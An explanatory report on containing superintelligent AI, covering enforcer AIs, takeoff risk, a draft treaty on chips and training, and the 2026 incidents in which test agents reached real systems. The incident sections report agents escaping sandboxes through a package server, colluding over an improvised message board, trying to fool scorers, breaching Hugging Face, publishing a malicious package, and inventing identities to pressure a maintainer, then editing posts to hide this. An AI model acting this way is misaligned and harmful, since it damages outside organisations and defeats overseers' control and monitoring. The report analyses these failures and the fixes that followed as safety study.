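Sotala and Yampolskiy think a community of AIs that police one another might stop a single AI that goes wrong, and might notice a takeoff sooner than people would. It would not help if most of the AIs had the same flaw. An AI could also take off too fast for the network to stop, even if the network were a hundred times more intelligent than humanity. They discuss this kind of enforcement as an external constraint, but conclude that it is a way of implementing internal constraints, because it works only if most of the enforcers have values compatible with human values.

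### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a single enforcer that would protect humanity for a limited time. It would be about as far above humans as humans are above apes, which he regards as only mildly superhuman. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge number of robots. Its programmed goals would include:

- keeping those goals unchanged and not rapidly increasing its own intelligence
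- preventing technologies that threaten its ability to carry out its other goals
- helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity
- avoiding actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance
- listening to thoughtful people who believe it has misinterpreted its goals
- handing control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel acknowledges that the 200-year figure is arbitrary. In his later paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he also considers a Nanny that would hold back dramatically superhuman AI forever.

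Goertzel's case depends on the Nanny being much easier to build than a superintelligence that is reliably good for humanity. But according to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems. Goertzel himself calls specifying its goals a "tough problem, without a perfect solution". He would instruct the Nanny to listen when people say it has misunderstood a goal, but he concedes that it might misunderstand that instruction too.

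Sotala and Yampolskiy see some promise in the idea but are unsure whether it is any easier to define goals that make an AI stop its rivals without harming people than to define safe goals for an AI that acts freely. Turchin and colleagues suggest weaker versions, such as a policing network of narrow AIs, or a surveillance system with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. These would be easier to control but less able to stop a capable rival.

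### The enforcer's own power

An AI that can prevent anyone on Earth from building a rival may be powerful enough to rule the world. Goertzel's Nanny clearly is, since it is supposed to hand over control of the world and must have that control first. In Barrett and Baum's terms, it has a decisive strategic advantage. The Nanny is the only AI that is not contained, so avoiding a catastrophe depends mainly on its goals.

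This could still be a good trade. Suppose that ten independent projects each have a 5% chance of producing an AI that causes a catastrophe. The probability that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Now add an enforcer with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe itself. If it doesn't, it cuts the risk from the ten projects by 90%. The total risk becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.40 ≈ 0.09

The risk falls by more than three-quarters, because safety depends mostly on one project instead of ten. But if the enforcer's chance of causing a catastrophe were above about 38%, the world would be safer without it. These numbers are invented. The real risks are also unlikely to be independent, since a flaw in the methods for giving AIs safe goals could affect the enforcer as well as the ten projects.

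An enforcer may not always need decisive strategic advantage. Barrett and Baum write only that enforcers have "strategic advantage", and stopping a rival can take less power than ruling the world. People might also be able to control the enforcer in ways they cannot control its rivals. For example, the enforcer could run in a single data centre whose power supply they control. People could then switch it off, even if it were able to defeat AIs that they could not.

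Developers would in effect confine the enforcer and use it to contain the other AIs. But those restrictions could stop it from containing them. If it needs permission to act, a hard takeoff could be over before anyone answers. A rival might also attack the power supply.

Turchin and colleagues cite Daniel Dewey's distinction between a proactive AI, which prevents other AIs from being created, and a reactive one, which only limits their takeoffs or makes them safe. A reactive AI would leave most projects alone, but it would still need enough power to overcome an AI whose takeoff had begun.

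### One enforcer or several

If several enforcers are about equally strong, none of them has to dominate the world. Turchin and colleagues compare such a network to an immune system, with many AIs that together are more intelligent than any single rogue AI. The AIs would also have different goals, so a mistake in one AI's goals would not determine everyone's future.

The balance of power among the AIs lasts only if they benefit from cooperating and can settle disputes peacefully. Otherwise it could collapse into war or leave one AI in charge. Each AI may have a reason to attack first, as in Sotala's case of two rivals. One AI could also release a dangerous virus before the others could react.

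Takeoff speed affects whether a balance exists. Turchin and colleagues expect a slower takeoff to produce more AIs of similar ability, whereas a very fast one could put a single AI far ahead.

Several enforcers might also collude. Sotala and Yampolskiy consider it a central challenge to keep the AIs from uniting against humans instead of against misbehaving AIs. Together, the enforcers might have a decisive strategic advantage even if none has one alone. Sotala and Yampolskiy also doubt that there is a natural distinction between a collection of AIs and one AI spread over many machines. A police force made of copies of the same model could therefore behave much like a single dominant enforcer.

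Even without colluding, the enforcers could fail together. Suppose there are five, each with a 10% chance of having unsafe goals, and the balance holds as long as at least three are safe. If their flaws are independent, the probability of failure is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

If half of each enforcer's 10% risk comes from a flaw that all five share, there is a 5% chance that they all become unsafe at once, and the probability of failure rises to about 0.051, roughly six times as high. Adding more enforcers would not reduce it below 0.05. Sotala and Yampolskiy give a reason to expect shared flaws: developers are likely to reuse techniques from earlier AIs.

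Nobody has shown that such a balance would last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses defensive acceleration, a strategy of speeding up defensive technologies while governments regulate AI only lightly. Under this strategy, advanced AI would eventually reach many actors, including terrorists. The paper leaves open whether the strategy could lead to a stable world with many centres of power.

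### Human enhancement

Barrett and Baum also list human enhancement among the measures that could contain a superintelligence. Unlike an enforcer, enhancement does not act on the AI. They mention brain-computer interfaces and mind uploading, which would transfer a person's mind to a computer.

Whether making people stronger counts as containment depends on how one reads the glossary, which requires a restriction on the AI's "ability to affect the rest of the world". On one reading, that ability can be restricted without changing the AI, just as a better lock makes a burglar less able to enter a house. Stronger people might likewise make an AI less able to dominate the world. This reading suits decisive strategic advantage, which is relative to others' power, but it makes containment so broad that vaccines, spare power stations and better passwords could all qualify.

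A narrower reading of containment, in which something must restrict the AI, fits the fault tree better because enhancement appears there only as a support for limits on soft takeoff. When enhanced people keep an AI away from the equipment for making hardware, the containment is their control over access, and enhancement makes them better at it. If enhanced people only keep pace with the AI, they deny it decisive strategic advantage without limiting its takeoff. Enhancement is therefore best seen as something that can support containment or make it less necessary.

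Uploading is especially hard to classify because an uploaded person could help contain AI but could also be an AI that needs containing. Barrett and Baum include emulated human brains among their possible seed AIs. *First human upload as AI Nanny* proposes making the first uploaded person the enforcer, on the grounds that an upload would be more like humans than other AIs and so less risky. Turchin and colleagues note that there would be no separate AI to align, but the person's values might still conflict with everyone else's.

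Sotala and Yampolskiy consider uploading the most promising form of enhancement because biological brains would slow down any human-machine hybrid. An uploaded research team could run much faster than everyone else and use the extra time to work on AI safety, though its members would have to be extremely trustworthy. But AI might arrive before uploading, and would probably outperform uploaded people eventually. Barrett and Baum add that enhanced people might build an unsafe superintelligence.

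### Guardian AI in 2025 and 2026

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes an enforcer meant to have no goals of its own. The system, called Scientist AI, would develop theories and make inferences rather than act as an agent. As a guardrail for other AIs, it would judge whether a question or answer posed an unacceptable risk. A system with no goals would have no reason to use a decisive strategic advantage.

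But somebody could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and carrying out the answers. Under the proposal, Scientist AI would also guard against this, although a guard of the same design might have the same blind spots. The guard must also be at least as capable as the AI it watches, so its developers would have to keep up with the most advanced agents. And it could protect only the systems that somebody had attached it to.

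*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that AIs could scan each other's code and data for backdoors or questionable instructions. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) tested a "Guardian Agent" in groups of language-model agents. This agent read the messages between the other agents and ended the run if it judged that one was acting maliciously.

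The guardian reduced the attack success rate for every model tested, but some attacks still succeeded. When there was no attacker, the group's plans were about as good with the guardian (3.67 out of 5) as without it (3.56). The surrounding software let the guardian stop the run, so it did not have to overpower any other agent. If the guardian counts as part of the AI system, it is arguably confinement rather than enforcement from outside.

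An AI that is already loose has no such switch. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* explains why outside defences are still attractive. If they could stop a superintelligence that tried to do harm, they would also protect people from a criminal or company that controls an obedient one. Safeguards at the source might not provide that protection.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that fixed limits on training data, outputs and access become less reliable as attackers' agents improve, and favours intelligent systems that actively resist attacks. These systems would need many of the same skills as attackers, so one that was stolen or badly instructed could be dangerous.

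Tests of ways to stop agents from outside have had mixed results. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), the best method had an average success rate of 47.1%. A simple legal warning worked about 73% of the time on one agent with ordinary safety training, but only 0.16% of the time on an agent without it, the kind that most needed stopping. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that threats may not deter a powerful rogue AI, since it may not weigh consequences as a human adversary would. It also points out that developers currently train AI on the methods people use to detect malicious behaviour.

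Enforcers would also have to know which AI to stop. RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises included a simulated meeting of senior US officials after a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and establishing who was responsible emerged as a key need.

In 2025, Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, examined ways to fight a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. One was a "hunter/killer AI" designed to destroy it. Vermeer considered this more targeted than shutting down parts of the internet, but he thought the idea was speculative and was unsure it would work. He also warned that people might lose control of the hunter/killer AI.

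## The 2026 incidents in which test agents reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that AI agents had attacked people or organisations outside a security test. These incidents were much smaller than Vermeer's hypothetical worldwide rogue AI.

In each case, the agents were taking a cyber evaluation, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. The testers had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests and actions, to measure the most a model could do. Containment therefore depended largely on the test environment.

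### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test called ExploitGym broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

Each agent ran in an isolated container with no direct connection to the internet. It could install software packages only through a shared server inside OpenAI's network. That server could connect to the internet, so any agent that found a way to misuse it could reach the internet through it.

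The trouble began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run could not download a file it needed and left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began exchanging messages the same way. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. In late June, agents being tested on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff who investigated found the improvised message board but advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. After the server crashed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and a few minutes after midnight agents were on the public internet again.

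METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on the week that followed. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files through the package server, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198.

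The investigators disagree about what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI thinks they were looking for the solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. In both accounts, their goal was a passing score. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

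The agents got into Hugging Face's systems through flaws in its software and login credentials that users had left exposed online. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one part of the system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face noticed first and cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach, who draws on the company's timeline. On 16 July it announced that it had caught and contained an attack "by an autonomous AI agent", without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data.

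OpenAI found out about its own part only after a further alert on 19 July, about agents taking over parts of its infrastructure. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack.

Hugging Face may have been only partly responsible for ending the intrusion. METR found that many of the agents' runs had stopped early on 12 July, the day before the cut-off, and could not establish why. Its investigation was also limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

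In Barrett and Baum's terms, the containers and network rules were attempts at confinement, because OpenAI built them into the system the agents ran on. The agents got past them through a channel whose designers had not foreseen this use, one of the escape routes that Barrett and Baum take from Bostrom. The staff who responded to alerts were part of containment but not confinement. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

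### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents, and it published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found six test runs, out of 141,006, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs made up three incidents and affected three organisations. The earliest dated from April.

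All six runs used test environments from Irregular, an outside company. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name, obtaining credentials and several hundred rows of data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, Python's public package registry. Fifteen real systems installed it in the hour or so it was available, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

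Only PyPI stopped any of this as it happened, when its security systems automatically removed the package. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. No live monitoring at Anthropic caught them either, and the company might not have reviewed the transcripts so soon without OpenAI's disclosure.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of that defence. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real, and that the models were reckless in pursuing their tasks. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still took offensive actions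 and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped by luck, because it usually carried on when researchers reran its transcript.

The assessment also added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. A wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

Here too the agents were supposed to be isolated, so confinement failed, but no agent had to break out. The only network safeguard was a sentence in the prompt saying that Claude had no internet access, and such a sentence does not restrict what a model can do. It may even have made matters worse by giving Claude a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

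### AISI's open connection

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which AISI ran a security challenge 122 times across seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a skilled human attacker. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The 21% rate for Mythos 5 is a poor estimate of how often it would behave this way, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and that agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a code-sharing site, which later agents found and used. AISI had also misconfigured some of the prompts, which led the agents to conclude wrongly that they could solve the challenge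 only by going outside it. The misconfiguration does not fully explain the behavior, since agents acted similarly in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

The gravest of AISI's cases involved an open-source project, which one agent tried to get to accept malicious code. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

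AISI detected the activity on 28 July, when a general security tool happened to flag data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They might have acted days earlier with monitoring designed to follow the evaluation.

AISI had never attempted network confinement, so none failed. It had put the agents in virtual machines to keep them away from its other systems, and that restriction held. But AISI reports that no agent tried to break out or attack its systems, so this was not much of a test of the virtual machines.

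### Whether containment held

In Barrett and Baum's fault tree, containment of a superintelligence can fail because the AI escapes or because the developers never put any containment in place. None of these agents was a superintelligence, but the distinction is still useful here. OpenAI's agents escaped. Anthropic's agents had an open connection from the start because of a mix-up with a contractor, and AISI's had one because AISI wanted a realistic test. Barrett and Baum list neither reason among those why developers might omit containment.

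| Measure | Type | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off the internet | Confinement | Agents got past it | Missing by mistake | Omitted on purpose |
| Protecting the tester's other systems | Confinement | Agents got past it | No breach reported | Held, but no agent attacked it |
| Classifiers that block dangerous actions | Confinement | Switched off | Switched off | Switched off |
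| Staff who can stop a run | Containment only | Let one run continue in June; stopped the runs on 19 July | Learned of the incidents after the runs had ended | Stopped the runs on 28 July |
| Action by outsiders | Containment only | Hugging Face cut off access | PyPI removed the package | A maintainer refused the code |

On Barrett and Baum's definition, containment fails only if an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, and no agent did. Strictly, confinement did not fail either, for the same reason. But a restriction confines an AI only if it is what keeps the AI from gaining that advantage, and OpenAI's isolation could no longer do this once the agents were past it. Confinement had therefore failed in the sense that matters to a developer, although the agents were still nowhere near a decisive strategic advantage.

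For the same reason, it is hard to say that containment succeeded. It succeeded only if one of these agents would otherwise have gained the power to dominate the world, and nothing in the reports suggests that. The agents were trying to pass tests, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had any goal beyond the task. But the test is capacity rather than intention, and nobody knows exactly how far the agents could have gone. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. An AI that used such credentials to disable the monitoring might have kept going for much longer. Even that would have been far from world domination, so it is more accurate to say that the incidents never tested containment at that threshold.

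The incidents did test several things on which containment of a stronger AI would depend, including how quickly people notice an escape. Eleven and a half days passed between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and the alert that led OpenAI to shut down the runs. AISI took up to three days to notice. Anthropic discovered the January incident in August. A fast takeoff, in Bostrom's sense, could have finished before any of these testers noticed.

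The incidents also show that safeguards can easily fail together. OpenAI relied on the package server to give agents access to software while keeping them off the internet. It also wanted to stop the agents from communicating, but they got around both restrictions by misusing that server. Monitors can also share a weakness with the AI they watch. When Anthropic tested some new monitors on the old transcripts, those that read a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to the same false conclusion that the internet was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

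### How much outsiders contributed

Hugging Face cut off the agents six days before OpenAI shut down the runs, and its records helped OpenAI establish what had happened. Without Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI might have treated the events of 19 July as purely internal for some time, although the stolen credentials would probably have led it to Hugging Face eventually.

Restrictions on commercial AI models also made it harder for Hugging Face to contain the models attacking it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that commercial models refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The company instead used an open-weight Chinese model on its own machines.

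The open-source maintainer deserves similar credit. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. In another case, a member of the public was suspicious of an agent's code and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment.

Whether all of these defences count as containment depends on how broadly the word is read. Cutting off an agent's access restricts what the agent can do, so Hugging Face's response fits Barrett and Baum's definition fairly well. A maintainer's habit of checking code is more like the better lock on a house, and would exist even if there were no AI. These defences are also uneven. The organisations that Anthropic contacted had not noticed the break-ins, and the maintainer's refusal is weak evidence of how people would cope with an AI far more persuasive than Mythos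 5.

The outsiders had not agreed to take part in the tests, and some had to deal with the consequences. Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace its credentials. An investigator who worked on METR's report, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last.

### What the testers changed

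On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, along with models derived from it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says that work on the company's safeguards had become more urgent because of the attack and because of early evidence that Astra, its next major model, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

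Halting training gives developers time to repair the environment before they put a more capable model in it, but it does not confine an AI that already exists. OpenAI removed the package server from its research environment and now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network control. In June, the staff on call had let a suspicious run continue after an alert. OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

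OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is the company's own estimate, made after it had studied the attack.

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July. For several weeks it also paused its riskier environments for reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for success. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has added a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to follow a set of rules:

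- The environment has no internet access by default, and testers check this before every evaluation.
- Testers first have the model try to break out, under close supervision and without an internet connection.
- They confirm that the task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task are more likely to look for one elsewhere.
- A monitor follows each run live and ends it if the model goes outside the permitted scope.

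The prompt must also tell the model what it may not do, rather than only describe its surroundings. If somebody misconfigures the network, "you do not have internet access" may become false, but "you should not access the internet" still applies. Instructions are closer to goal safety than to confinement, since they work only if the model is disposed to follow them. Still, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products.

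Training may also be helping, though not enough to replace isolation. In a simulated version of the misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures predict behaviour on the real internet.

AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default, and is adding network controls and live monitoring. Evaluations without internet access are less realistic and cannot show everything an agent could do online, but AISI hopes finer controls will preserve most of the realism. It also holds that good containment should not depend on a model "choosing not to test its boundaries".

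These changes apply to the organisations that made them and to their testing partners, so a developer with weaker safeguards could still expose everyone else to the same risk. A developer that takes time to strengthen its safeguards may also fall behind its competitors. OpenAI has since argued that confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress. Anthropic wants the industry to adopt a lawful, verifiable way to coordinate that pace as soon as possible.

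## An international agreement to stop superintelligence, and limits built into chips

Governments could use a treaty to bind developers that will not adopt safeguards voluntarily, although it would also affect many people who have nothing to do with dangerous AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft of such a treaty. The paper is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit.

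They want to halt work on superintelligence until people can build it safely, which could take decades. They think a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years. The draft therefore starts with those two countries, which would then try to bring in nearly all the others.

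### What the agreement forbids

Members may not develop superintelligence, deploy it or try to do either. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI with enough cognitive ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This threshold differs from decisive strategic advantage. If domination is harder than destruction, as the EA Forum entry suggests, an AI could meet the treaty's definition before it could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

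Nobody can reliably predict what an AI will be able to do before training it, so Scher and colleagues use the amount of computation as a proxy. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train an AI without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must hand over their code and data for review and use only approved techniques. Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run on site, and the agency that runs the agreement can pause it.
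- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- Further training of a finished model is illegal above 10²³ FLOP, even if the model is older than the agreement.

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using these models, since many are freely available to download and no government could recall them. The cap on further training is meant to stop anyone from making them much more capable.

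Limits on computation would not work for long by themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, the time until a model that now needs 10²⁴ FLOP needs only 10²² is

log(10²⁴ ÷ 10²²) ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

After that, anyone could train such a model without telling the inspectors. A single invention could bring the date forward. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, as much as nearly two years of ordinary progress would.

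The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them. The agency would ban some of this research and monitor the rest. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think governments could enforce the restrictions, partly because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. A small group developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to find, and they admit that the agreement would fail if such a group succeeded.

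### Finding and monitoring the chips

To check the training limits, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, members would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility declared to the agency. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners of large data centres could leave their chips where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a shared facility and use them remotely.

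The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips run at half their top speed with low-precision arithmetic, at which 16 of them perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second:

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or 2 years

The owner of an undeclared cluster could therefore reach the lower limit in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one. Ten such clusters working together perfectly could reach the upper limit in about ten weeks. The draft forbids linking clusters in this way and restricts research on distributed training to keep such linking difficult.

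Large data centres are easy to find because of their size and electricity use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. For small sites, governments would rely on sales records, mandatory reporting, police investigations and whistleblowers, who could receive asylum.

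New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to make those processors. China's growing chip industry complicates tracking. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared facility, and countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy them.

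One might think that new chips will soon outnumber the old ones, so that nobody needs to search for those already sold. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on what share of the total they make up. If 50,000 hidden chips are enough to train a dangerous AI, they remain enough when the world has ten times as many monitored ones. (The 50,000 is an invented figure.)

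Inside a declared facility, inspectors have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). They could use cameras, measure power consumption, or rerun a sample of the operator's reported work. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so slow cables between chips can prevent training while still allowing inference. Chips that inspectors cannot verify would have to stay switched off.

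Inference is the weak point of this arrangement. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. By Anthropic's own ratings, Claude now leads a sizeable share of the company's AI research, and it does that work through inference. Governments signing an agreement now would have to monitor what existing models are working on as well as whether anyone is training new ones. Scher and colleagues warned that such monitoring would become harder the longer governments waited, and might become impossible.

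### Enforcement and the path to adoption

Members who suspect a secret project can request an inspection at short notice, and the host country must grant access within 24 hours. But an executive council must approve the inspection unanimously, and at first the council consists only of the United States and China. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own sites, though doing so would look suspicious. Each may still watch the other with its own satellites and intelligence services, and the draft forbids hiding anything from them.

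Under the agreement described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a member has five days to answer an inquiry. If the council confirms a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the member give up hardware or call for sanctions. Members can also restrict trade, freeze assets or go to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they can carry out targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities that are developing superintelligence, including those in countries that never joined. They must limit the harm to others, explain their actions publicly and end the attack when the work stops. The council reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate.

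A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and cooperate while the others make sure it does not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. A powerful country might refuse to comply.

MIRI suggests adopting these measures in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and start tracking their own chips. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. Next, they would negotiate limits and test inspection methods together. After that, they would sign the full agreement and try to persuade other countries to join.

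Barrett and Baum (2017), in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management*, had already listed the main drawbacks of regulation backed by treaties. It could be costly and obstruct harmless research, and it was unlikely to win universal agreement, so risky work could move to unregulated places. MIRI would address the last problem by acting against countries outside the agreement too, which makes the agreement more effective in theory but also more dangerous to enforce.

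Scher and colleagues accept that their plan has large drawbacks. People would lose some benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and a government could abuse its new powers to monitor researchers. They argue that staying on the current course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because an obedient superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. If it is a century away, people would live with the agreement's drawbacks long before they saw its main benefit.

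### Preventing an AI and restricting one

In Barrett and Baum's glossary, a measure that stops people from launching a seed AI counts as safety but not containment, because there is no AI yet for it to restrict. Their fault tree also lists the creation of a seed AI and the failure of containment as separate conditions, with probabilities P₂ and P₃.

Much of MIRI's agreement is prevention in this sense. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI from advancing before anyone creates a system that can automate AI research, and such a system would be a seed AI or close to one. The same rules would also restrict a seed AI that already existed, because they would obstruct all three of Barrett and Baum's routes to takeoff. An AI would have trouble running on more hardware if inspectors watched the chips, developing faster hardware if chip research were illegal, or improving its own software through training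 if the cables were too slow. These restrictions are takeoff limits, so they are containment.

| Part of the agreement | Before a seed AI exists: safety only | After a seed AI exists: also containment |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | People cannot train one | It cannot train a more capable successor |
| Monitoring of chips | Secret projects lack hardware | It cannot easily spread to more hardware |
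| Limits on research | People learn less about how to build one | People cannot help it improve its software or chips |
| Attacks on data centres | The project ends | The AI stops, if it has no copies elsewhere |

The right-hand column depends on physical control. A treaty imposes duties on people, so the agreement would restrict an AI that took over a data centre only if inspectors noticed and somebody could cut the power. None of the measures in the table is confinement as it stands, because each needs governments, inspectors or manufacturers to act.

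Which column applies today is debatable, because current models do part of the work of building their successors, but people direct that work. Someone who thinks this makes them seed AIs would call a ban on training the next generation containment, and someone who doesn't would call the same ban prevention.

In Barrett and Baum's model, a review board could either stop a seed AI project or require it to use containment.

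The distinction matters for the arithmetic, because P₃ is the probability that containment fails given that somebody has built a seed AI. Suppose that without a treaty P₂ is 0.8 and P₃ is 0.5. A treaty cuts P₂ to 0.2, but the projects that remain are secret ones that avoid inspectors and take few precautions, so P₃ rises to 0.9. The probability that somebody builds a seed AI and containment then fails changes from

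0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40

to

0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

These numbers are invented, but they show why P₃ is a misleading measure of such a treaty. Containment fails more often among the AIs that people still build, yet the overall risk falls by more than half.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

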